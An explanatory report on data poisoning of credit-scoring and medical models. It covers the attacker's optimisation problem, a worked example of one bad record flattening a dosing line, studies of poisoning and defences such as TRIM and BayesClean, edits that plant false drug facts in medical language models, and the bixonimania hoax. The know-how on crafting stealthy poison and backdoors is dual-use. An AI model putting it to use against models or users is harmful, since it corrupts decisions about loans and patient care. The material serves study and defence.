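# Data poisoning in automated lending and medical diagnosis: failures, harms, liability and safety checks

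## How lending and diagnostic models learn from data

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a machine-learning model learns from in order to change how the model behaves. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan. Hospitals use them to look for disease in scans, set drug doses and answer clinical questions. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm works out which features went with which outcome, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Anyone who can alter the records of those cases can therefore change later decisions without changing the software.

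In a hypothetical case, a self-employed electrician who has never missed a payment applies for a $10,000 loan. The lender's model estimates her chance of default at 12%, and the lender turns her down because it rejects everyone above 10%. Her file contains no errors, but someone had altered the model's training data so that loans repaid by earlier self-employed borrowers appeared as defaults.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case in medicine. A hospital network's radiology model starts to miss early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups, because an insider added about 250 corrupted images to a training set of a million. The errors look like health disparities that doctors already know about, so staff take years to find the cause.

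### From loan application to interest rate

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers to make the model's outputs fit a set of past cases as closely as possible. Each case consists of inputs and a label, the recorded answer the model should learn to predict. In lending, the inputs describe a borrower at the time of application, and the label records whether the borrower later repaid.

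FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes the traditional method. It is a chapter of the manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US regulator, gives its bank examiners. The text dates from 2007, but its outline is still useful. The developer draws a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 "good" ones, 1,000 "bad" ones and about 750 applicants whom the bank rejected. For mainstream borrowers, "good" usually means little or no late payment. "Bad" usually means a payment 90 days or more overdue, a history of late payment, a debt the bank has written off, or a damaging public record such as a bankruptcy. Each bank sets its own definitions, so the labels already reflect a judgement.

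The developer may start with hundreds of possible inputs and keep the few that predict best. Common choices are past repayment, current debt, length of credit history and time with the current employer. Lenders' AI systems also use financial statements and transaction histories, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. For applicants without a credit score, these systems may use rent and utility payments.

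The model uses these inputs to estimate the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a stated period. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) covers methods ranging from logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability, to random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many small decision trees.

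Corrupted labels harm all of these methods, but the effect is easiest to calculate in a very simple model that uses the past default rate of people like the applicant. Suppose the lender holds records on 1,000 self-employed borrowers, of whom 40 defaulted. The model estimates the electrician's risk of default at 4%. If someone changes 80 of the 960 repaid loans to "defaulted", the records show 120 defaults and the estimate rises to 12%. A real model combines many features, so the shift would not match this calculation exactly, but it too learns who defaulted only from the recorded labels. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, that inverted default labels can lead a model either to approve risky loans or to deny legitimate borrowers.

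To turn a probability into a decision, the lender chooses a cutoff by weighing the income from extra approvals against the losses they would bring. Some banks have a person review applications that fall in a middle band. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) presents a system that approves low-risk applicants, sends moderate-risk ones for review and rejects high-risk ones, with a further set of rules that sets an interest rate based on the risk category.

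The link between risk and price runs through expected loss, the average amount that a lender should count on losing on a loan. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), from the body that sets international banking standards, gives the formula. In plain words it reads:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed

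The share lost is the fraction of the debt the lender cannot recover, for instance by selling collateral. Suppose it is 60% and the electrician still owes the full $10,000 at default. The expected loss is 0.04 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $240 with the correct default probability of 4%, and $720 with the corrupted 12%.

Banks treat expected loss as a cost of doing business and recover part of it through the price of credit. On a one-year loan, the electrician would need to pay very roughly 2.4 percentage points of interest to cover an expected loss of $240, or 7.2 points to cover $720, before the lender's other costs. A lender with a more generous cutoff might therefore approve her and overcharge her, and she would have little reason to suspect it. If the corruption instead made borrowers with a true default risk of 12% look like 4% risks, the lender would collect enough to cover $240 per loan but lose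 $720 on average. Under the Basel rules for banks that use their own risk estimates, the probability of default also helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, so underestimating it would lower that requirement too.

Before a model goes into use, its developers normally run a held-out test, which evaluates the model on data they set aside from training. Under FDIC guidance, a credit model is valid if its scores on the held-out accounts separate good borrowers from bad ones and rank them in the right order.

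### From scan to diagnosis

A diagnostic model learns in the same way, but its inputs are images, such as X-rays or tissue slides, or entries from a patient's record. The label might come from a radiologist's reading, a biopsy or a diagnosis code. After training, the model gives each new image a score, say between 0 and 1, and the software flags the case for attention if the score is above a threshold set by the hospital or the manufacturer.

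A diagnostic model's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. If 100 of 10,000 people scanned have cancer and the model flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. If it leaves 9,405 of the other 9,900 unflagged, its specificity is 95%, and the remaining 495 people get a false alarm. Lowering the threshold for flagging a scan would catch more cancers but cause more false alarms, and raising it would do the opposite. The best threshold depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary follow-up.

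Poisoning can shift this balance without changing the threshold. Suppose some tumour images in the training data are labelled "clear". The model may learn to give similar tumours lower scores, so a tumour that would have scored 0.6 now scores 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it is no longer flagged for review. Sensitivity has fallen, though the settings on the hospital's screen are unchanged. Corruption that raises the scores of healthy people would instead lower specificity and send some of them for unnecessary biopsies. Abtahi explains that the false association lies in the model's learned weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so a wrong result looks just like a right one.

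Dosing models predict a quantity, whereas diagnostic models predict a yes or a no. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls predicting continuous values regression and predicting categories classification. A model for the blood thinner warfarin, for example, might take a patient's age, weight and other medicines as inputs, with the dose that eventually suited each earlier patient as the label. Dosing models are judged by the size and direction of their errors, because sensitivity has no direct meaning for a continuous value. Too little warfarin leaves a patient exposed to clots, and too much can cause bleeding.

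Language models that answer clinical questions learn in several stages, each with its own data. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the web, with the actual next word serving as the label. They then train it on examples of questions with good answers. Often people also rank alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. A hospital may add a last round of training on its own material, for which Abtahi assumes 1,000 to 5,000 clinical examples in one scenario. Because this set is far smaller than the original training text, a few bad examples make up a much larger share of it. The finished model may draft notes, suggest possible diagnoses or reply to patients directly. Its output is text, with no single score to compare with a threshold, and a wrong statement about a drug can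 be as fluent as a correct one.

### Where the data come from and who could alter them

Much of the information used in American consumer lending passes through three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *How do credit reporting companies get my information?* lists banks, card issuers, car and mortgage lenders and debt collectors among their sources. These firms voluntarily report balances, credit limits and payment status, and the bureaus buy public records such as court judgments from specialist providers. Companies that use credit reports may also supply the data, as the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus* (2023) notes. A false entry from one lender can therefore end up in the training data of another that has never dealt with the borrower.

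The FDIC manual gives an example of how missing data can lower a credit score. Some banks did not report their customers' credit limits. A scoring model might then substitute the highest balance a customer had ever drawn, which made the customer look closer to the limit than they were and could lower the score. This was not poisoning, because nobody intended harm, but a deliberate change to the data could affect scores in the same way.

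Borrowers also supply data when they state their income, job and housing on an application. The lender may later use those answers, together with the repayment record, to train its next model. Some lenders also use data on loans made elsewhere. Upstart, an American company that runs an AI lending platform, reports in its *2025 Annual Report* that its training data exceeded 100 million repayment events at the end of that year. For its latest model, it linked the records of past applicants to similar loans that people had taken out elsewhere. The company says this made the model much more accurate for borrowers it had not previously won. There is a sound statistical reason to want such data, but part of the training set came from other firms' systems, where Upstart had no control over who could edit it.

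Hospital data have even more points of entry. Abtahi counts hundreds of places where training data for health care may originate, including outpatient clinics, imaging centres, pathology laboratories and devices in patients' homes. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators can add or edit records as part of their jobs, without needing access to the model's code. His most elaborate scenario requires no insider. Recruits pose as patients and give scripted histories, which the clinic's transcription software adds to the medical record. He rates his confidence in this scenario as low and knows of no precedent for it.

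Many institutions rely on models that vendors have trained. A hospital may buy a finished diagnostic product, or adapt a general medical model that another company trained. Abtahi estimates that corrupting such a model at its source could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. Banks also buy models, and vendors are sometimes unwilling to share formulas, assumptions or code. The bank then typically gets a validation report from an outside party, so it can judge the training data only indirectly.

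The web is the largest source of training data for language models and has the fewest controls on who can add to it. According to NIST, even an adversary with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

### Retraining as a second chance

All of these openings remain after the model goes into service. Models lose accuracy as the economy and the customer base change, so their owners retrain them on newer data. Upstart, for example, updates its model throughout the year. Each update gives anyone who can influence the new records another opportunity to affect the model. The model's own decisions also shape the new data, most obviously because refused applicants leave no repayment history. Zeng and colleagues see this reuse of outputs as a main reason a small distortion in a financial model can persist and grow.

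The real-world attacks that NIST lists all exploited this kind of updating. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, within a day of its release. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-checking service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that ransomware family.

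No bank or hospital appears in that list, and NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Abtahi argues that routine hospital work gives people that control every day. He seems right about the access, but his eight scenarios are threat models, and he presents no case of anyone using that access to poison a model.

### Three forms of poisoning

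An attacker may want a model to fail in general or only in chosen cases. Two surveys of the research, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), sort attacks by this aim into the same three forms:

- Indiscriminate poisoning raises a model's errors across most cases.
- Targeted poisoning changes decisions for a chosen person, group or topic and leaves the rest mostly intact.
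- A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

The electrician's loan refusal resulted from targeted poisoning, because the false labels were all for self-employed borrowers. The missed lung cancers could have resulted from targeted poisoning or a backdoor, depending on whether the model fails on everyone in the affected groups or only on scans that carry a particular mark.

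## What counts as data poisoning

All three forms of poisoning meet four conditions. Someone changes data by altering records, adding false ones or deleting true ones. They do so deliberately, to influence a model. A model then learns from the data, and its behaviour shifts as a result. The false default labels behind the electrician's refusal meet all four conditions.

Other events can spoil a model's decisions but meet only some of these conditions, and they need different repairs. For example, retraining on clean records would help the electrician but would not stop an applicant with a forged payslip.

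### Errors, drift and other attacks

An honest mistake, such as some banks' failure to report credit limits, is not poisoning, however much damage it does. In 2022, a coding error at Equifax gave lenders wrong credit scores. In Britain, a software fault caused the QRISK2 calculator to give patients wrong heart-risk scores. These two cases are even further from poisoning, because no model was trained on false data in either.

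Training text for language models contains many false claims that nobody planted. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates how many documents in three large training collections support disputed medical claims. In one of them, Dolma, it estimates that about 46,000 documents support a link between vaccines and autism, and 27,000 support ivermectin for COVID. Most of the people who wrote those pages presumably believed them and were not trying to influence a model. A page planted to mislead a model could read exactly the same, so a reader may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a page was planted.

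Drift can make a model inaccurate even when every record in its training data is correct. For example, if a recession doubles the default rate among self-employed borrowers, a model trained on data from before the recession will underestimate their risk.

An attacker can also alter the input to a trained model without changing its training data. An applicant might forge a payslip to overstate her income, or someone might edit a scan before the software analyzes it. Abtahi separates such attacks from poisoning because they manipulate particular inputs and leave the model itself unchanged. A forged payslip therefore does not affect the model's decisions about later applicants.

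Someone with access to a finished model can change its weights directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues did this by altering about 1.1% of a language model's weights. Their method treats one layer as a store that links a subject, such as insulin, to facts about it. It then calculates how to change that layer so that it links the subject to a false fact instead.

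The researchers tried this on 1,025 medical facts. The altered models became much more likely to complete a sentence with the false fact, even when they reworded the prompt, and performance on ordinary text stayed the same. After one edit, a model described nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts.

Han and colleagues edit false statements directly into a model, which they distinguish from data poisoning because it leaves the dataset unchanged. They compared this with further training on the false statements, which they treated as the equivalent of poisoning. Direct editing worked better on all four of their measures, including how well it left unrelated answers unchanged. They worry that someone could download a shared model, edit it and upload it again for hospitals to use. Inspecting the original training data would not reveal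 the edit.

Data poisoning is hardest to distinguish from cases where a chatbot retrieves a false document while answering a question. Many chatbots search the web or a private library before they reply, and add what they find to the user's question. A false document can then change the answer without changing the model's weights. If the library's owner deletes the document, the problem ends without retraining.

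Many people also use "poisoning" for planting a web page that a chatbot finds by searching. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. A day is too short for several companies to train and release new models, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, not through training data as Schneier's title suggests. Stoner's *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain* also distinguishes the two methods, noting that an attacker must get material into training data months or years before it has any effect, while planting a page for search is faster and cheaper.

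### Fraud in credit files

Lenders reuse old applications and credit reports as training data, so a lie someone told to get one loan can later affect decisions about other people. The clearest example is "credit washing", in which people falsely claim that a thief ran up a debt they owe. US law requires credit bureaus to remove negative information that resulted from identity theft, so the bureau deletes the debt from the person's report. ACA International, the debt collectors' trade body, says this makes a credit report look better than it should, at least for a while.

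There is official evidence that the practice exists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, runs IdentityTheft.gov, where victims can file reports. CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association, notes that the FTC stopped requiring a police report in 2017. CDIA also quotes a September 2021 report by the FTC's inspector general, which described "significant patterns" of possible fraud in complaints from the first half of that year. Unlike the bureaus, the inspector general has no interest in discrediting disputes.

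In a court complaint, the FTC alleged that a credit-repair operation had filed false identity-theft reports since at least 2018, charging from several hundred dollars to more than $1,500. The company allegedly took millions of dollars from consumers and usually filed the reports without their knowledge, according to a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *FTC Stops Alleged Credit Repair Scheme that Filed False Identify Theft Complaints* (2022). The FTC obtained an injunction in March 2022. The company's owner fought the charges in court, according to Frank on Fraud's *FTC Investigator Uncovers Credit Washing Fraud*, so these remain allegations. They don't show how many false disputes are filed nationwide or how many of the credit files altered by them end up in training data.

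Suppose a lender has records on 10,000 borrowers with honestly clean files, of whom 200 (2%) defaulted. Adding 500 borrowers with washed files, of whom 100 defaulted, brings the total to 300 defaults among 10,500 files that look clean. The model cannot distinguish the two groups, so its estimate of default risk rises to about 2.9% for both. If the lender expects to lose 60% of the balance on each default, its expected loss on a $10,000 loan rises from $120 to about $171, and honest borrowers help pay for the increase.

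The error can also make loans look less risky than they are. Some lenders train their models on loans that other firms made, so a disputed debt may be one of the training cases. If 100 of 1,000 such loans defaulted and successful disputes remove 40 of the defaulted loans from the records, 60 defaults remain among 960 loans, and the apparent default rate falls from 10% to 6.25%.

Synthetic identities raise a similar problem. A fraudster creates a fictitious borrower from real and invented personal details, repays small debts to build a good credit history, then borrows as much as possible and disappears. A model trained on such files may overestimate the risk of lending to genuine borrowers with short, spotless histories, such as young people and recent immigrants.

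Credit washing and synthetic identities are fraud that contaminates training data, but they fall outside the definition of data poisoning because the borrower wants a loan today and is not trying to change a future model. This holds even though the data are deliberately falsified and a model may learn from them and change. If a credit-repair firm filed false disputes in bulk so that the next model would stop penalising late payments, that would be poisoning, even though each deleted debt might look the same in the file as one removed by credit washing.

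### Bixonimania

In the case of an invented eye disease, the purpose is clear, but it is uncertain whether any chatbot learned about the disease through training. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. She made up "bixonimania", a condition that supposedly turns eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. In the Scientific American podcast interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she had in mind Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for training.

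Her team published two blog posts in early 2024, then posted two papers in April and May to a preprint server, where researchers share work before peer review. An attentive reader would almost certainly have noticed that the papers were a joke. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation with "advanced trickery". It describes a trial on fifty "made-up individuals" and reports the strongest effect in skin types Q and Z, though the real scale runs from I to VI.

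Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature, gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "intriguing and relatively rare", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and offered bixonimania only after she had ruled those out.

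Some doctors also believed the hoax. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited the hoax. The journal, Cureus, retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, and Nature published its report on 7 April. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania*, which had been online for almost two years.

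The dates suggest that the chatbots at first retrieved information about the disease from the web rather than learning it in training. The earliest blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first paper on 26 April, yet chatbots were already repeating the claim in April. Developers normally need much longer to collect data, train a model and release it. Gemini's answer about blue light is also too specific to be a guess from the name, so it probably drew on one of the team's pages.

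Later answers are harder to explain because by 2025 developers had released models whose training data could include the hoax. A chatbot might have learned about bixonimania in training, looked it up, or both. Osmanovic Thunström points out that chatbots now take in live information from the internet. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, attributes the answers to both training data and the way chatbots generate text. But an AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

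A better test would be to turn off web search and ask the same questions of two models, one with training data ending before March 2024 and one with data running well past that date. If only the newer model could describe the disease, it had learned about it in training. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine reports such a test.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study of Russian propaganda in chatbot answers, gives some further reason to suspect search. In April 2025, researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions based on known false claims and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited Pravda, a network of Kremlin-linked websites. Nearly all the Pravda citations were in answers to questions about obscure details that reputable sources had not covered. The researchers found little evidence that anyone had manipulated the models on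 purpose, and concluded that the chatbots had mostly run into "data voids", topics with little reliable information.

The study was small and did not test the chatbots with search turned off, so it cannot rule out that they had learned the false claim in training. Still, bixonimania was an almost perfect data void, because nobody had reason to write an accurate page about a disease that did not exist. Osmanovic Thunström attempted data poisoning, and chatbots gave wrong answers because of what she wrote. The attempt succeeded as poisoning only if a model learned the claim, and the public evidence does not establish whether any did.

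### The record in lending and medicine

Neither NIST's list of real attacks nor Abtahi's review contains a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a credit or diagnostic model in use. Abtahi rates his confidence in five of his eight hypothetical scenarios as medium and in three as low. He reserves a high rating for scenarios with direct support from studies relevant to health care.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. Abtahi estimates that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect one, and sometimes years. His reasoning is plausible, because the resulting errors can look like ordinary bias or drift. A bank or hospital that did find an attack might also prefer not to publicise it.

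Poisoning may be a poor way to make money. A dishonest borrower can lie on an application and have the loan within days. To profit from poisoning, the same person would have to get enough false records into the data, wait for the lender to retrain its model, and hope that the new model favoured people like them. Even then, much of the benefit would go to strangers with similar files. Poisoning could be more worthwhile for an organised group that planned hundreds of applications.

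This argument is weaker in medicine. The possible motives Abtahi lists include sabotaging a hospital, undermining a rival and harming a particular population. Han and colleagues add that a drug company might want a model to recommend its product. None of these motives requires a quick payment, so the shortage of confirmed medical cases is harder to explain by a lack of incentive.

### Whether intent matters

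Intent affects the legal consequences. Someone who corrupts records on purpose may have committed a crime, and the lender or hospital may be able to sue them. After an honest mistake, any legal dispute is more likely to be about whether the organisation took reasonable care.

Intent also affects where the errors are likely to be. Random typing mistakes scatter across a dataset and partly cancel out, but an attacker can put every false record where it will do the most damage and can try to avoid the cases the developer will test. Attackers also adapt. If a hospital deletes records an insider falsified, the insider may falsify others, so investigators need to find out who made the changes as well as correct the data.

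But investigators cannot reliably infer the motive from the pattern. Honest errors can be just as concentrated, as when the missing credit limits affected customers of particular banks. A fraudster or a real victim of identity theft may have had a debt deleted, and the lender may never learn which.

The motive makes very little difference to the injured person. The electrician loses the same loan whether someone falsified the earlier records or a clerk imported them incorrectly, and a patient whose cancer goes unseen loses the same months of treatment. It makes sense to keep intent in the definition, because a deliberate attacker may try again, but to leave it out of the decision about whom to help. A hospital that discovers 250 mislabelled tumour images should start contacting the patients whose scans the model may have misread before it knows whether the mislabelling was deliberate.

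## Poisoning that makes the whole model worse

An attacker might use indiscriminate poisoning to make a hospital's dosing software useless, or to push a lender into so many bad decisions that it has to abandon its model. The attacker wants the average result to be as bad as possible and has no particular victim in mind. But the attacker can influence the model only by supplying some of the records it learns from.

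### The attacker's problem

Researchers usually write this as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, did so for linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker's problem is:

choose B to maximise W(V, θ′)

where θ′ is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ B, θ)

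- D is the set of honest training records, B is the set of bad records the attacker adds, and D ∪ B is the two sets together.
- θ (theta) stands for the model's adjustable numbers, mainly its weights, and θ′ for the values that training settles on.
- L is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the records it learns from. In linear regression it is the average squared error, sometimes with a penalty for large weights.
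- V is a set of honest records on which the attacker measures the damage, and W is the model's error on them.

The second line describes ordinary training, except that some of the records are false. The attacker can change only B, but B affects θ′, and θ′ determines W. To judge any set of bad records, the attacker therefore has to work out which model would result from training on it. The attacker can also add only a limited number of records, and their values have to stay within the range of the honest data.

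The attack is indiscriminate if V is a cross-section of all borrowers, because the attacker is then trying to raise errors for everyone. The same two lines would describe targeted poisoning if V contained only self-employed borrowers.

Linear regression is fairly easy to poison. Training normally has a single best solution, which shifts smoothly when a record changes. The attacker can therefore calculate which small change to a poisoned record would do the most extra damage, make that change, and repeat. This usually produces a harmful set of records, though not necessarily the worst possible one.

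### An example with five patients

Suppose the right dose of a drug depends on how fast a patient's body breaks it down. A hospital has four correct records, (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), where the first number is the speed and the second is the dose that suited the patient. The best-fitting line predicts all four doses exactly. Its slope is 1, so the predicted dose rises by one unit for each extra unit of speed.

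An attacker now adds the record (5,0), a patient who supposedly broke the drug down fastest and needed none of it. The best-fitting line becomes flat at a height of 2, so the model recommends a dose of 2 for everyone. That is double what the slowest patient needs and half what the patient at (4,4) needs.

One record can do this because training minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The original line misses the bad record by 5, which adds 25 to the sum. The flat line misses the five records by 1, 0, 1, 2 and 2, and those squares add up to 10. Training therefore produces the flat line, which makes moderate errors on several patients instead of one large error.

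If the attacker adds the bad record (5, t), the fitted line has slope t/5. With t = 5, the false patient fits the pattern and does no harm. Each unit below 5 lowers the slope by 0.2. If the hospital's software rejects negative doses, the attacker does best with t = 0, which raises W, the average squared error on the four honest patients, from 0 to 1.5.

Deleting the record with the largest error and refitting the line does not reliably repair the model, because (4,4) and (5,0) are both exactly 2 away from the flat line. Deleting (5,0) restores the slope of 1, but deleting (4,4) gives a slope of −2/7, so the model recommends smaller doses for patients who need larger ones. The genuine patient at (4,4) would get about 1.1 units instead of 4. That patient's record is about 2.9 away from the new line, further than any record still in use, so anyone who rechecked the errors would seem to have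 confirmation that deleting it was right.

### Warfarin doses and loan rates

Jagielski and colleagues tried the same family of attacks on a model that predicts warfarin doses and one that predicts loan interest rates. The experiments are eight years old and used simple linear models, so they are weak evidence about the products that banks and hospitals buy today. They are still useful because they allow a direct comparison between lending and medicine.

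The medical data covered 5,700 patients, with inputs such as genetic variants and other medicines. The loan data came from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. The researchers used 1,400 records from each dataset and trained on a third of them. The highest poisoning rate they tested, 20% of the training set, therefore required only about a hundred bad records.

One of the models attacked was LASSO, a form of linear regression whose penalty pushes many weights to zero. At 20% poisoning, the attack changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half of the patients, and by at least 359% for one patient in ten. At 8% poisoning, the change was at least 75% for half of the patients. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and a 139% increase would raise that to about 72 mg. Any change above 100% must be an overdose, because a dose can't be cut by more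 than 100%.

Poisoning harmed the loan model less, possibly because a linear model fitted the loan data poorly to begin with. Interest rates did not rise and fall in straight lines with the inputs, so the honest records were already scattered widely around the fitted line. An attacker's bad records may therefore have stood out less and shifted the line less than they would have if the honest records had been close to it. The researchers suggest this explanation but did not test it separately.

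Damage also looks smaller in a poor model for a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose poisoning adds an unrelated error of 2 percentage points to each predicted interest rate. If the clean model's typical error was 0.5 points, it rises to about 2.1, four times as large. If the typical error was already 4 points, it rises only to about 4.5. Borrowers are no better off in the second case, because the poisoning has moved their rates just as much.

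The loan model was also unrealistic as a pricing system, because its inputs included how much of the loan the borrower had paid off, which no lender knows when it sets the rate.

These results assume an attacker who knows the training data and the method. But bad records designed using a substitute dataset instead of the real training data did about the same or slightly more damage to the warfarin and loan models.

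### How little poison is enough

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) tested a much smaller share of bad data than 20%. They used a warfarin dataset assembled by a consortium of 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average. They poisoned 2% of the records, roughly what one dishonest contributor could manage, and assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a smaller sample of similar data.

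The researchers trained seven types of model. Poisoning raised the average dosing error by a median of 29%. For LASSO, the error rose from 8.49 to 11.20 mg a week. The researchers counted a dose as acceptable if it was within 20% of the dose that suited the patient. Poisoning cut the number of patients with an acceptable dose by a median of 21%. If 50 patients in 100 had received an acceptable dose from the clean model, about 40 would from the poisoned one.

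Poisoning also raised the error of the neural network, a more flexible model, by 23%. Its error was already higher before the poisoning. Across 26 datasets from many fields, 4% poisoning roughly doubled the squared error of most of the models.

Huber regression was the exception on the warfarin data. Its average error rose from 8.40 to 8.46, and slightly more patients received an acceptable dose than before. This method squares small errors, as ordinary regression does, but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of any one extreme record.

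The example of the five patients shows why this can help. If training added up the errors without squaring them, the honest line would have a total error of 5 and the flat line 6, so training would choose the honest line. Huber regression combines the two methods, and whether it would keep the honest line depends on the error size at which it switches between them.

Huber regression performed much worse in tests by Jagielski and colleagues. On a third dataset, of house prices, their attack raised the squared error of an ordinary linear model about 60-fold, and using Huber regression made that error more than three times larger. The results probably differ because the two attacks used different kinds of bad records. Müller and colleagues kept the details of real patients and gave them extreme doses, so each bad record had a large error, and Huber regression gives less weight to large errors.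 Jagielski and colleagues chose the inputs as well as the outcomes. A record with unusual inputs can pull the fitted line towards itself until its error no longer looks large. Their attack also used up to ten times as much poisoned data.

The 8.46 figure therefore gives a hospital little reassurance, because it shows only that Huber regression withstood one kind of poisoning at one rate. An attacker who knew the hospital used this method could choose another kind.

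### TRIM and its guarantee

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM, a more careful version of throwing out the worst record. It needs to know how many of the training records are bad, and then works as follows:

1. Pick a random set of records as large as the honest part of the data, and fit a model to it.
2. Measure that model's error on every record, including those left out.
3. Keep the same number of records as before, choosing the ones with the smallest errors, and fit the model again.
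4. Repeat until the training loss stops falling.

Some bad records may survive this process, but they should be the ones close to the honest data, where they do little harm. In the researchers' tests on LASSO and a similar linear model, TRIM brought the squared error to within 1% of the clean model's, or better, against all their attacks.

It also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let α be the number of bad records for each honest one. For ordinary linear regression, the guarantee is:

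average squared error on a share 1 − α of the honest records ≤ 1/(1 − α) × average squared error of the clean model

With 200 bad records and 1,000 honest ones, α is 0.2, so the error can be at most 1.25 times that of a model trained on clean data. The proof is unusual and valuable because it requires no assumption about how the attacker designed the bad records.

However, the guarantee covers only about 800 of the 1,000 honest records, and the other 200 could in principle all be self-employed borrowers. It also holds only if TRIM finds the best possible set of records to keep. Checking every combination would take far too long, so TRIM improves its selection step by step and can get stuck on a worse set.

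TRIM can easily get stuck in the five-patient example. It starts from one of five possible sets of four records. If it leaves out (5,0), it finds the correct slope of 1. If it leaves out (1,1), it gets stuck at a slope of −1/2, and if it leaves out (3,3) or (4,4), it ends up at −2/7. Leaving out (2,2) produces the same tie as before. Running TRIM from all five starts and keeping the result with the lowest loss would solve this example, because the correct line fits its four records perfectly. In a large dataset, a few restarts wouldn't guarantee finding the correct line.

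A more practical problem is that TRIM has to be told how many records are bad. The researchers gave it the true number, but a lender cleaning real data would not know that number and could not be sure there were any bad records at all. Müller and colleagues showed that guessing too low or too high hurts. A low guess leaves bad records in the data, while a high one makes TRIM remove the honest records that the model fits worst. In a warfarin dataset, these may well come from patients with unusual requirements, whose data the model needs most.

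iTrim, a version of TRIM, estimates how many records are poisoned. It runs TRIM with a series of assumed shares and measures the training error each time. While poisoned records remain, removing more of them cuts the error sharply. Once they are gone, further trimming makes little difference, so iTrim stops. On the warfarin data with 2% poisoning, it brought every model's error to within 3% of what it was without poisoning. But the method relies on a sudden change in the training error, which may not occur if the poisoned records resemble honest ones.

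### When bad records look ordinary

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) found that defences such as TRIM and Huber regression often fail against less conspicuous poisoning, and sometimes make the model worse than it would be with no defence.

Their proposed reply, BayesClean, replaces the ranking of errors with a range of plausible values. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a prediction for each record and also an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty has two parts:

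variance of the prediction = noise in the data + uncertainty about the weights

BayesClean estimates both from the training data itself. It accepts records close to the prediction, flags those further out for inspection and rejects the most distant. In tests, the researchers also rejected the flagged records.

Suppose the model expects a dose of 30 mg a week for a certain patient and puts the plausible range at 20 to 40 mg. BayesClean would keep a record of 33 mg but remove one of 70 mg. If many bad records conflict with the clean ones, the estimated noise rises and the range widens. This should make BayesClean slower to discard clean records when the data are badly contaminated, which is when ranking by error is least reliable. Enough poison can pull the model so far that clean records have larger errors than bad ones. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss bad records at about 24%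 poisoning, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of bad records.

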